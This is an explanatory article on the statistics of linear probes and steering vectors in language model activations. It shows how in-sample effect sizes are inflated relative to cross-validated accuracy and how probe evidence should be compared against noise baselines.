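# Cross-validated probe accuracy and in-sample effect size as evidence for a learned representation

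## What is measured: activations, directions and separation scores

Researchers report cross-validated probe accuracy and in-sample effect size to support the claim that a language model has learned to represent a concept, such as truth, pain or being tested. They run sentences with and without the concept through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and look for a single direction in the space of those numbers that separates the two groups. Effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the spread within them. Probe accuracy is the share of sentences that a simple classifier puts in the right group. Researchers compute the in-sample effect size on the sentences they used to find the direction, and the cross-validated accuracy on sentences they held out.

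A reliable truth direction would let an overseer check whether a model represents its own statement as false, without having to trust what the model writes. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives this as the aim of its work on simple true and false statements.

### From a sentence to a point in space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Those numbers can serve as coordinates, which makes each activation a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

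A sentence has many tokens, so researchers must choose which activation represents it. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of the statement, at layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, because swapping activations around that point changed the model's output on whether the statement was true. Braun used the answer token, such as A or B in a multiple-choice question, at layer 13. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

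### Building a direction and projecting onto it

A direction is a vector in activation space. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activation of one class from the average activation of the other, which gives the difference of means. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference-of-means direction, true minus false, is (2, −1). A new activation is projected onto this direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, so an activation of (2.5, 1) gets a score of 2.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 4. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0, so a classifier with its threshold at the midpoint, 2.5, labels the new statement true. The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 coordinates, and each statement still gets a single score.

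A linear probe is any classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. The common training method is logistic regression, which starts from arbitrary weights, turns each weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights until the training sentences get high probabilities for their correct labels. The final weights are themselves a direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes the difference of means as a geometry-oriented probe, which presupposes that a truth direction exists, and logistic regression as a statistics-based probe, which is fitted only to make the observed labels probable.

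Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This separates the sentences better, but the vector no longer points along the direction in which truth varies. The difference of means still points along that direction but separates the sentences a little less well. Multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within the classes, corrects for the interference. The result is called linear discriminant analysis, and its direction matches that of logistic regression given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes.

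A poor score along one direction is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. In Braun's illustration, two clouds of points overlap heavily along the line through their means, but a classifier tilted differently still separates them fairly well. A concept might also follow a curve in activation space, in which case no single direction would capture it.

### Three scores for the separation

Cohen's d measures how far apart the sentence scores of the two classes lie. It is the mean score of one class minus the mean score of the other, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which for classes of equal size is the square root of the average of the two variances. A d of 1 means that the class means are one pooled standard deviation apart. Braun calls the same quantity d′, its name in signal detection. Doubling the direction's length doubles both the difference in means and the standard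 deviation, so d does not change.

Accuracy needs a threshold as well as a direction. Scores above the threshold count as one class and scores below it as the other, and accuracy is the fraction of sentences classified correctly. It is misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 90 per cent of the sentences are true, a classifier that always answers "true" is 90 per cent accurate. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) gives this as a reason to use two alternatives: the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, and the area under the ROC curve.

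That area, which most probing papers write as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen sentence without it, counting ties as half. With 100 sentences per class, a program can compute it without the curve by comparing all 10,000 pairs. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and chance is 0.5.

### Converting one score into another

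If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, d determines the other two figures. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for the lower class and mean d for the upper class. If the classes are the same size, the best threshold is d/2. A sentence from the upper class is misclassified only if its score falls more than d/2 below the class mean, which has probability Φ(−d/2). By symmetry, the lower class has the same error rate, so accuracy is 1 − Φ(−d/2) = Φ(d/2).

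AUROC is the probability that a random sentence from the upper class scores higher than a random one from the lower class. If the scores in each class are normal with variance 1, the difference between the two scores has mean d and variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2 and AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

| Cohen's d | Accuracy, Φ(d/2) | AUROC, Φ(d/√2) | Errors in 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(0.50) = 69.1% | Φ(0.71) = 0.760 | about 62 |
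| 2 | Φ(1.00) = 84.1% | Φ(1.41) = 0.921 | about 32 |
| 4 | Φ(2.00) = 97.7% | Φ(2.83) = 0.998 | about 5 |

The accuracy formula is a standard textbook result that is also used in fields unrelated to language models. *Finite-Resolution Identifiability and Measurement Design for Molecular Conformer Spectroscopy* (2026) applies it to distinguishing two shapes of a molecule, where an error rate below 5 per cent requires a d above about 3.29.

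The table also shows that the usual labels for effect sizes can mislead. Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, benchmarks that *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes as arbitrary. A "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 65.5 per cent, which means the probe misclassifies about a third of its sentences. An effect of that size may be interesting in a psychology experiment, but a lie detector with that error rate is not much use.

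Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the formula that converts d to AUROC and tested it on real and simulated data. Their version requires normally distributed scores but allows the two classes different spreads, provided that d uses the average of the two variances. In 9,298 heart-attack patients, with age as the score and death within 30 days as the class, the observed AUROC was 0.759 and the formula gave 0.760. In simulations, the formula was very accurate up to AUROCs of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 and less accurate above that, with errors that grew as the scores became more skewed. Many published probes have AUROCs in that upper range.

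The accuracy formula is more fragile because it requires equal spread. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) drew 2,000 pairs of samples for each combination of mean difference, spread, skew and sample size. Cohen's d stayed close to its true value throughout. They also used d to compute the overlap between the two distributions as 2Φ(−|d|/2), which is twice the error rate in the derivation above. This overlap was inaccurate when one group had five times the spread of the other. The probability of superiority, which is another name for AUROC, was inaccurate when the means differed.

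A projection score sums thousands of coordinates, and such sums often look roughly normal, but a data set built from two topics can easily produce scores with two peaks. It is safer to compute accuracy and AUROC directly from the scores and use the formulas only to check whether the reported figures are consistent with each other.

### The measure and the data are separate choices

Suppose one paper reports that a truth direction separates true from false statements with d = 4, and a second reports a cross-validated accuracy of 75 per cent for the same direction-finding method on the same model. The difference between effect size and accuracy is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the formulas convert a d of 4 to an accuracy of 97.7 per cent, and an accuracy of 75 per cent to a d of about 1.35. The first thing to check is whether the two teams scored different sets of sentences.

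Researchers compute an in-sample score on the same sentences they used to build the direction or train the probe. They compute a held-out score on sentences they did not use to build the direction or to choose the layer or any other setting. The last condition is easy to break. A researcher who tries all 32 layers and reports the best one has used the test sentences to choose the layer. Cross-validation gives held-out scores without permanently setting aside any data. It splits the sentences into, say, five groups, builds the direction on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every sentence has been scored once with a direction it did not help to build.

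Either measure can go with either kind of data, which gives four possible figures.

| | In-sample: the sentences that built the direction | Held-out: sentences kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Too large. Example: the d′ that Braun computed from projected training activations | Legitimate. Build the direction, freeze it, project the new sentences, take the gap and the spread from their scores alone |
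| Accuracy or AUROC | Too large. Example: the oracle baseline of Marks and Tegmark, logistic regression fitted to the test set itself | Legitimate. Examples: the 80/20 split of Marks and Tegmark; the mean test accuracy of 73.1% that Aoki and colleagues report for their probes |

In practice, effect size tends to be computed on the same sentences used to fit the direction, and accuracy on held-out sentences. Any score computed on the training sentences is inflated, because the direction partly fits their accidental features. In-sample accuracy is inflated at least as badly as in-sample effect size. When the activations have more coordinates than there are training sentences, logistic regression can nearly always classify the training set perfectly, whatever the labels are.

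Held-out d is more informative than accuracy when the classes are well separated. As d rises from 4 to 8, accuracy rises only from 97.7 to 99.997 per cent, so the two cases are hard to tell apart by accuracy on 200 test sentences, but d still distinguishes them. The held-out d must keep its sign, because the classes may come out in reverse order on new sentences, and an absolute value would count that failure as a success. This can't happen in-sample for a difference-of-means direction, which points from one training mean to the other and so always puts them in the expected order.

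An in-sample effect size is sometimes sufficient, for example when ranking data sets against each other. Braun compared 36 data sets of the same format, with 250 training questions each, to find out why adding a direction to the activations steers some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all. Computing d′ in-sample inflates it for every data set, but this does limited damage to the ranking as long as the inflation is similar in each. Braun tested steering itself on 500 separate prompts. The same d′ values are too high as estimates of how far apart new activations would lie.

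### Five claims inside one sentence

The statement "the model has a learned representation of X" contains at least five claims, and a separation score supports some of them much more strongly than others.

1. X can be read from the activations on new sentences. Held-out accuracy above chance supports this directly, for new sentences of the same kind.
2. More can be read than the fitting procedure yields by itself. To check, researchers project onto directions drawn at random, or shuffle the labels and rerun everything.
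3. More can be read than the words alone give. If every sentence about pain contains "hurt" or "ache", a word counter with no access to the model may do just as well.
4. More can be read than an untrained network gives. A network of the same design with random weights also turns sentences into thousands of numbers, and a probe can often get something out of those. The word "learned" depends on this comparison.
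5. The model uses it. The test is to interfere, for example by ablation, which removes the component of the activations along the direction, and to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A later claim can hold when an earlier one fails. A program that only counts words can detect a review's sentiment from the word "terrible", but a model may still rely on an internal sentiment direction to write its reply. In that case the fifth claim holds and the third fails. The reverse also happens. Marks and Tegmark found that several kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but their directions differed widely in how far they could push the model into treating false statements as true.

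Aoki and colleagues' work also bears on the third claim. An earlier experiment had seemed to show that models can control their own internal representations when they receive a probe's output as feedback. But an outside observer could work out the target from the text alone, so the models may just have written text that matched it. When Aoki and colleagues fixed the output sentence and did not disclose the target, the effects were small and did not hold up across models and data sets.

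### The running example

The ground truth for real activations is unknown, so the running example is simulated. It has two classes with 100 sentences each. Each "sentence" is a random point in p-dimensional space, equal to its class mean plus spherical normal noise, with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. The two class means are exactly 2 apart.

The direction with the largest d runs from one mean to the other, and the true separation along it is d = 2. For two normal classes with equal covariance, *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) identifies this largest d with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the means after rescaling every direction by its spread. Here the spread is 1 in every direction, so the rescaling changes nothing. For d = 2, the table of conversions gives a true accuracy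 of 84.1 per cent and a true AUROC of 0.921. No classifier can beat these figures on new sentences except by luck, however much training data it has. Ushio and colleagues call this ceiling the Bayes-optimal performance.

Any other direction does worse, by an amount that depends only on its angle θ to the best one. Its true separation is d = 2 cos θ. A direction 60 degrees from the best has d = 1 and sorts 69.1 per cent of new sentences correctly. At 90 degrees, d is 0 and the direction sorts sentences no better than chance.

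Spherical noise is a simplification, because real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. This unevenness is usually summarized by the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes of the cloud (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix), divided by the sum of their squares. Ten axes with equal variance give an effective dimension of 10. If one axis has variance 9 and the other nine have variance 1, the result is 18² / 90 = 3.6. Under spherical noise the effective dimension is p. The set-up leaves p open because the gap between in-sample and held-out figures depends on it.

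## Why a direction separates its own training sentences too well

Suppose a researcher runs 200 sentences on any subject through a model with 4,096 numbers per activation and labels each sentence by a coin flip, getting 100 heads and 100 tails. The coin has no effect on the activations, so no direction represents "heads". If the researcher builds the difference-of-means direction from these two groups and scores the same 200 sentences along it, Cohen's d can still be about 9. At that distance the groups do not overlap, and a classifier with its threshold at the midpoint gets all 200 coin flips right. On 200 new sentences with new coin flips, it would get about half right.

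### Where the separation comes from

In the running example, the noise is spherical with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, which makes the size of the effect easy to derive. In a single coordinate, the average of 100 heads sentences misses the true mean by about 1/√100 = 0.1, and so does the average of 100 tails sentences. The difference between the two averages has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, so its typical size is 0.14, which is too small next to a standard deviation of 1 to look like a finding.

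Each of the 4,096 coordinates of the difference-of-means direction is one of these gaps. The coordinate is +0.14 where the heads sentences happen to average 0.14 higher, and −0.14 where they average 0.14 lower. Because each coordinate has the same sign as its gap, every accidental gap raises the heads scores relative to the tails scores. The squared gaps add up to about 4,096 × 0.02 = 81.9, so the direction is about √81.9 = 9.05 long. Once the researcher rescales it to length 1, the gap between the two mean scores is also 9.05.

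The spread of the scores within each class is still 1. The noise has the same spread in every direction, and for normal noise the way sentences scatter around their class average is independent of where that average falls. So d is 9.05 / 1. With n sentences per class and D dimensions, the general result is

in-sample d on pure noise ≈ √(2D/n).

For D = 50 and n = 100 this gives 1, and the direction still sorts 69 per cent of the coin flips correctly.

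When the variances are unequal, the formula for pure noise still holds if D is the effective dimension instead of the number of coordinates. Let the variances along the principal axes be λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The squared accidental gap along axis j is about 2λⱼ/n, and the total is 2Σλ/n. The direction gives more weight to the axes with high variance, because the accidental gaps are larger there, so the variance of the scores along it is a weighted average of the λs, Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the total squared gap by this variance gives d² ≈ (2/n) × (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the last factor is the effective dimension.

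A layer's effective dimension, D, can be far smaller than its number of features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained a small simulated network with 1,024 features to recover two hidden numbers. After training, two axes held 56.6 and 43.0 per cent of the variance, so the effective dimension was about 2. When the same network had random weights, its top two axes held 13.8 and 11.5 per cent, so its effective dimension was at most about 31. With 100 sentences per class, coin-flip labels would produce an in-sample d of about 0.2 in the trained network and at most 0.8 in the random one, compared with 4.5 if all 1,024 features varied equally. Layer size is therefore a poor guide to how much inflation to expect, and a researcher has to compute D from the activations.

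### Adding a real difference between the classes

Now let the true class means lie a distance Δ apart. The difference-of-means direction is the sum of a real part, of length Δ, and an accidental part, of length about √(2D/n). In a space with many dimensions the accidental part is almost at right angles to the real one, so the total length follows from Pythagoras, and with a spread of 1 the length is again the in-sample d:

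in-sample d ≈ √(Δ² + 2D/n).

For new sentences the accidental part is worthless, because their own accidents are different. What matters is how closely the direction lines up with the true one. The cosine of the angle between them is the real part divided by the total length, Δ/√(Δ² + 2D/n), and the true separation along a direction at angle θ is Δ cos θ. This gives

held-out d ≈ Δ²/√(Δ² + 2D/n).

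The table applies both formulas to the running example, in which Δ = 2 and the best possible AUROC is 0.921.

| Sentences per class | D | Angle to the true direction | In-sample d (AUROC) | Held-out d (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 27° | 2.24 (0.94) | 1.79 (0.90) |
| 100 | 4,096 | 78° | 9.27 (about 1) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 55° | 3.49 (0.99) | 1.15 (0.79) |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 24° | 2.20 (0.94) | 1.82 (0.90) |

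With 100 sentences per class, the distortion is modest at D = 50. At D = 4,096, the in-sample d is more than four times the true separation and the held-out d is less than a quarter of it. Their product is always Δ², so noise inflates the in-sample d by the same factor by which it shrinks the held-out d. Only the ratio D/n enters the formulas, so it takes about 10,000 sentences per class in 4,096 dimensions to get roughly the same distortion as 100 sentences per class in 50 dimensions.

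In 4,096 dimensions with 100 sentences per class, the in-sample d is 9.05 when there is no concept and 9.27 when there is a concept with a true d of 2. It varies by about 0.5 from one sample of sentences to the next, mostly because 200 sentences determine the spread only to within about 5 per cent. An in-sample d of 9.2 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the concept is there. The held-out d when the concept is present is only 0.43, but it does measure how well the direction separates new sentences.

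This idealised derivation assumes equal class sizes, independent sentences, normal noise that is spherical and the same in both classes, and a D large enough for sums of squares to be close to their averages. If variances are unequal, the pure-noise formula still works with the effective dimension in place of D. That substitution isn't enough for the formulas containing Δ, because the result then depends on whether the true difference lies along an axis with high or low variance. Near-duplicate sentences break the independence assumption. A hundred sentences produced from ten templates carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the inflation can be much larger than the formulas predict for n = 100.

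Pairing reduces the separation that noise alone produces. Many data sets contain the same question twice, once with each answer, so the two activations share most of their accidental features, which cancel in the subtraction. If the members of a pair correlate at r in every coordinate, the pure-noise d shrinks to √(2D(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.9, D = 4,096 and n = 100, it falls from 9.05 to 2.86. For paired data, the coin flip decides which member of each pair counts as heads, which is the same as giving each difference a random sign before averaging. The audit method in *SteerCheck* (2026) generates comparison directions this way.

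### Fitted probes can separate anything

A probe that adjusts its weights to fit the labels can do much more with the same accidents than the difference of means can.

Cover published the relevant result in 1965. He counted how many ways of splitting N points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. In p dimensions, with the boundary passing through the origin and the points in general position (meaning that no subset of p or fewer is linearly dependent), the number is

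2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, p−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. When N is no larger than p, the sum runs over every term in its row of Pascal's triangle and comes to 2^(N−1). The total is then 2^N, which is every possible labelling. So for 200 sentences in 4,096 dimensions there is always a boundary that classifies all of them correctly, whether the labels stand for truth, pain or a coin.

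A direction can still separate randomly labelled sentences when N is greater than p, although this is no longer guaranteed. The reference article *Cover's theorem* describes the formula as the memory capacity of a perceptron, a single unit that thresholds a weighted sum just as a linear probe does. When p is large, a perceptron can almost certainly memorise random labels for up to 2p points, but almost certainly not for more. With 4,096 coordinates, the limit is about 8,192 sentences, which is more than many probing data sets contain.

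A low effective dimension protects a probe with unrestricted weights from in-sample inflation less than it protects the difference of means. The effective dimension counts the axes with a substantial share of the variance, but such a probe can also use an axis with a tiny share by giving it a very large weight, so separability depends only on whether the activations vary at all in enough directions. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to logistic regression, which limits the use of low-variance axes. For classes of equal size, the direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. The in-sample figures of a penalised probe therefore tend to fall between the finite inflation derived above and complete separation.

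Besides classifying the training sentences perfectly, a direction can give every heads sentence a score of exactly +1 and every tails sentence a score of exactly −1. Finding its weights means solving 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions when the activations are linearly independent. Along any such direction, the class means differ by 2 and the spread within each class is 0, so the in-sample Cohen's d is infinite.

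Statisticians call this data piling, because the training points pile up on two spots when projected onto the direction. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) credits the first discussion of it to Marron and colleagues in 2007, and gives the condition for complete piling, which is that the number of dimensions must be at least one less than the number of points. *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) studies the piling direction that puts the two spots farthest apart.

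In the running example, the difference of means has an in-sample d of 9.27 and the maximal piling direction has an infinite one, but they are about equally bad at sorting new sentences. The 200 training sentences vary around their two class averages along 198 independent directions. Removing those directions from the difference of means gives the maximal piling direction. With spherical noise in 4,096 dimensions, this takes away only about 5 per cent of the squared length, so the held-out d is about 0.42, against 0.43 for the difference of means.

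A direction can still be useful when the training points pile up along it. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) covers the limit in which the number of dimensions grows while the number of training points stays fixed. In that limit, there can be directions along which independent test points also pile up, and classification of new data becomes perfect. The training scores look the same whether or not the direction is useful, so a researcher can't use them to tell which kind they have found.

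### An old problem with using data twice

The error is much older than language models. Statisticians call it double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review the practice in *Inference conditional on selection*. They trace concern about it back to Koopmans in 1949 and quote Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues documented it in neuroscience, where it is also known as circular analysis. In a typical case, researchers pick out the brain regions that respond most strongly to a stimulus, then use the same scans to report how strongly those regions respond.

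One example in the review closely resembles the coin-flip experiment. Biologists often group cells by how active their genes are, and then test which genes differ between the groups. The grouping guarantees that some will. In simulated data with no real groups, the usual 90 per cent confidence interval for such a difference contained the true value only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a medium signal and 91 per cent for a strong one. Picking the largest of several noisy estimates did worse. When there were no real differences among the candidates, the interval for the largest estimate contained the true value in fewer than 1 per cent of data sets.

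Neufeld and colleagues note that double dipping does the most harm when the signal is weak, and the formulas for the difference of means follow the same pattern. With D = 4,096, n = 100 and a very large true separation of 30, the in-sample d is 31.3 and the held-out d is 28.7, so it hardly matters which one a paper reports. At a true separation of 2, the in-sample d is 9.27 and the held-out d is 0.43. The in-sample d is therefore most misleading when the concept is subtle and the data set is small, which is when researchers most need a reliable number.

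Computing the difference of means amounts to searching every direction of length 1 and keeping the one with the largest gap between the two class averages, even though the formula is fixed. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, shows that a search of this kind shifts the reported estimate from the truth by σw/√n on average. Here σ/√n is the standard error of a single candidate, and w is the Gaussian width of the candidates, meaning the average size of the largest chance fluctuation among them. For all directions in D dimensions, w is about √D, and for a gap between two class averages, σ is √2. The shift is therefore about √(2D/n), which matches the coin-flip result.

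Biau's condition for the shift to persist as data sets grow is that w² must be of the same order as n. For a difference of means, this means that the effective dimension must be comparable to the number of sentences per class. His derivation assumes that every candidate has the same true value. This is true when the labels are coin flips, because the true gap is then 0 along every direction, but not when the classes really differ.

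His other result is about replication. In his simplest example, an analyst has 100 observations for each of 2,981 independent candidates, all with a true value of 0, and reports the largest average. The reported average is about 0.35, with a standard deviation of only 0.033, whereas a candidate fixed in advance would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two analysts with separate data would therefore report similar numbers, although the chance that they picked the same candidate is 1 in 2,981. Similarly, in the coin-flip experiment, two laboratories with different sentences would both report a d of about 9, but their directions would be almost exactly at right angles (a typical cosine is 0.016). A second team that gets the same large in-sample d has therefore confirmed nothing about the concept. Agreement between the directions would be much better evidence.

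Scoring the direction on sentences that weren't used to build it keeps the measured separation from being inflated, because the chance differences that shaped the direction don't carry over to those sentences.

### Steering vectors and the discriminability index

However, in-sample separation does seem to have some predictive value. The best evidence comes from research on steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. A steering vector is usually a difference of means, and the discriminability index d′, computed on the training activations, helps to predict how well the vector will work.

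For each of his 36 data sets, Braun measured how far steering moved the model's preference between two answers, such as a small reward now and a larger one later. Steering moved the preference the wrong way on about a third of the prompts on average, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent across data sets. The training d′ correlated significantly with the average effect of steering, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and the rank order of the data sets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, includes figures in which the two classes separate cleanly for the nine most steerable data sets and overlap for the nine least steerable.

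This would be hard to explain if in-sample d′ were mostly noise, but other measurements in Braun's thesis suggest that it wasn't. The difference between a pair's two activations was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable data sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Averaging 250 such differences divides the squared length of their random part by 250. So chance contributes roughly 2²/250, or 1.6 per cent, of the steering vector's squared length in the most steerable data sets and 4²/250, or 6.4 per cent, in the least steerable, perhaps somewhat more. By the formulas above, in-sample d′ should exceed held-out d′ by about the same percentages.

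This is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with Braun's other finding that, for most data sets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one built from 500. At this sample size, unpaired sentences that varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions would have produced a d′ of 5.7 from noise alone. Braun's pairs share a question and differ by one answer token, and the effective dimension is probably far below 4,096.

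Even a larger inflation would have left much of the ranking in place, because √(Δ² + 2D/n) increases with Δ when D and n are the same for every data set. But the inflation shrinks the differences between data sets with small Δ, so their order is the least reliable part of the ranking.

Braun's other projections lacked these favourable conditions. For these, he trained linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per data set, and scored those same activations. Even a poorly steerable data set separated completely along the discriminant direction. Cover's result guarantees that some direction will do this for 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions with any labels, so complete separation is no evidence about the behaviour. The d′ from logistic regression correlated with the d′ from the difference of means, but the d′ from linear discriminant analysis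 did not correlate significantly with it. One likely reason is that 1,000 activations can't determine the inverse covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, so the discriminant depends heavily on what the software substitutes for it. Braun's explanation is that the discriminant accounts for the shape of the clusters and so finds a different direction.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by in-sample d′ and tried steering only at the top few. The usual search tries every layer, which in their set-up took 110 runs per behaviour, for 22 layers and five steering strengths. Across five behaviours and three models, the top-ranked layer alone recovered a median of 83 per cent of the achievable improvement in multiple-choice accuracy. Trying the top three and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy recovered 97 per cent with 15 runs. The top-ranked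 layer was sometimes a poor choice. For hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, steering there raised accuracy from 36 to 48 per cent, compared with 80 per cent at the best layer. For sycophancy on the same model, it lowered accuracy from 86 to 82 per cent.

Layers can still be selected by d′ when it is inflated, for the same reason that Braun's ranking remains valid, because the layers of one model share their width, sentences and labels. Hundia and colleagues also judged the chosen layer by its steering accuracy on separate test questions, which would have exposed a bad choice caused by an accidentally high d′. Claims about representation usually lack such a check. The same geometry was less reliable for predicting the results of steering on single examples. An output's position along the difference-of-means line predicted whether steering would succeed on that example in multiple-choice data sets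 with a high d′, but not reliably in data sets with a low d′ or in open-ended text.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses a related measure called the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the two classes, summed over all coordinates. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed it on one half of each data set and measured steering on the other. Over six models and 38 data sets, it correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, and at 0.74 after they controlled for either the layer or the data set. For unpaired sentences with coin-flip labels, the ratio averages 1/n regardless of dimension, because the squared gap that arises by chance averages the total variance divided by n. In the running example, the ratio is about Δ²/2D + 1/n, which is 0.05 for D = 50 and 0.0105 for D =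 4,096. The 1/n term is 0.01 in both cases.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations with a known true direction. There the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the recovered and true directions. The spherical model predicts a similar relationship, since its squared cosine is 1 − 1/(n × ratio). So an in-sample score can indicate how good a direction is, provided the reader knows how high the score would have been with meaningless labels. Rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels estimates that level when no formula is available. Bhattarai and Alhanai call their result a correlation and note that some third factor could drive both the separation and the steerability.

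The argument from shared inflation fails when the data sets or models being compared differ in n or D. Suppose one team has a pain data set with 100 sentences per class and a true separation of 2, and a truth data set with 1,000 sentences per class and a true separation of 4, both in 4,096 effective dimensions. The in-sample d is 9.27 for pain and 4.92 for truth, so pain appears to be much better represented, although its true separation is half as large. On new sentences, d is 0.43 for pain and 3.25 for truth. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a larger model may have a higher effective dimension, which can raise its in-sample d even if it represents the concept no better.

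In-sample d can also rank layers wrongly, even when the sentences are identical. With 100 sentences per class, a layer with a true separation of 1 and an effective dimension of 500 has an in-sample d of 3.3, while a layer with a true separation of 2.5 and an effective dimension of 50 has 2.7. Choosing by in-sample d picks the first layer, although its direction has a held-out d of 0.3, compared with 2.3 for the second. Hundia and colleagues' results suggest that errors this large were uncommon in the middle and late layers they searched, but they trained on 300 examples per behaviour for multiple choice and 128 pairs for open-ended text. With 30 pairs, the noise term would be about ten times as large as with 300.

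Claims that a model represents a concept usually compare the score with zero, or with a label such as "large", instead of with another data set. The inflation from scoring a direction on its own training sentences doesn't cancel in that comparison. With 100 unpaired sentences per class and an effective dimension of 450, random labels produce a d of 3. If a paper reports a d of 3 without the effective dimension or a noise level, readers can't tell whether it reflects the concept or noise.

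## What cross-validated accuracy estimates

Cross-validation avoids the inflation by scoring each sentence along a direction computed without that sentence. In the running example, with 100 sentences per class, a researcher would run five-fold cross-validation as follows.

1. Shuffle the sentences and deal them into five folds, each with 20 sentences from each class.
2. Set one fold aside. From the other 160 sentences, compute everything that depends on the data: the average for centring, any rescaling or denoising, the direction, and the threshold between the classes.
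3. Project the 40 left-out sentences onto the direction and record their scores.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, so that every sentence ends up with one score.
5. Combine the scores into a single figure.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher first uses all 200 sentences to pick the 100 coordinates, out of 4,096, with the largest gaps between the classes, and then runs the five folds correctly on those coordinates. If the labels are coin flips, the accuracy should be 50 per cent, but it comes out at about 94 per cent. The left-out sentences helped to pick the coordinates, so the accidental gaps also appear in the left-out fold. Any step that uses the labels, including computing principal components from only one class, has to go inside the loop. Centring all the activations on one shared average does little harm, because that average doesn't depend on the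 labels.

In step 5, accuracy is the fraction of the 200 examples classified correctly. AUROC needs more care because the five directions differ in length and offset, so a score of 3 along one may not be equivalent to a score of 3 along another. The simplest solution is to compute an AUROC within each fold, from 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and average the five AUROCs. Pooling all 200 scores also works if the researcher first puts them on a common scale using only the training folds.

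### What the score describes

*Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana et al., 2016) reviews cross-validation for classifiers that read brain scans, where data sets also typically have a few hundred observations and many more coordinates than observations. It defines predictive power as the average error on an infinite amount of data from the same experimental process. Cross-validation estimates this error for a classifier trained on only part of the available data, so its accuracy estimates are biased downwards on small data sets.

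The held-out formula from the previous section gives the size of the bias in the running example, where the true separation is 2 and no classifier can be more than 84.1 per cent accurate.

| Folds | Training sentences per class | Accuracy, D = 50 | Accuracy, D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| 5 | 80 | 80.9% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90 | 81.2% | 58.1% |
| None (direction built from all the sentences, scored on new ones) | 100 | 81.5% | 58.5% |

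With five folds, the estimate is less than one percentage point too low. The in-sample estimate is too high by a much larger amount.

Five-fold cross-validation builds five directions, but the direction the researcher publishes or uses for steering is usually a sixth, built from all 200 sentences. Scoring it takes new sentences, because none were left out. The cross-validated accuracy estimates how well this way of building a direction works with this kind of data and about this many sentences. The researcher assumes that the sixth direction is typical of directions built this way.

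Any two of the five training sets share 120 of their 160 sentences, so their directions have a cosine of about 0.75 even when the labels are random. Agreement among the five directions is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept. Comparing directions from two halves of the data that share no sentences would be a better test.

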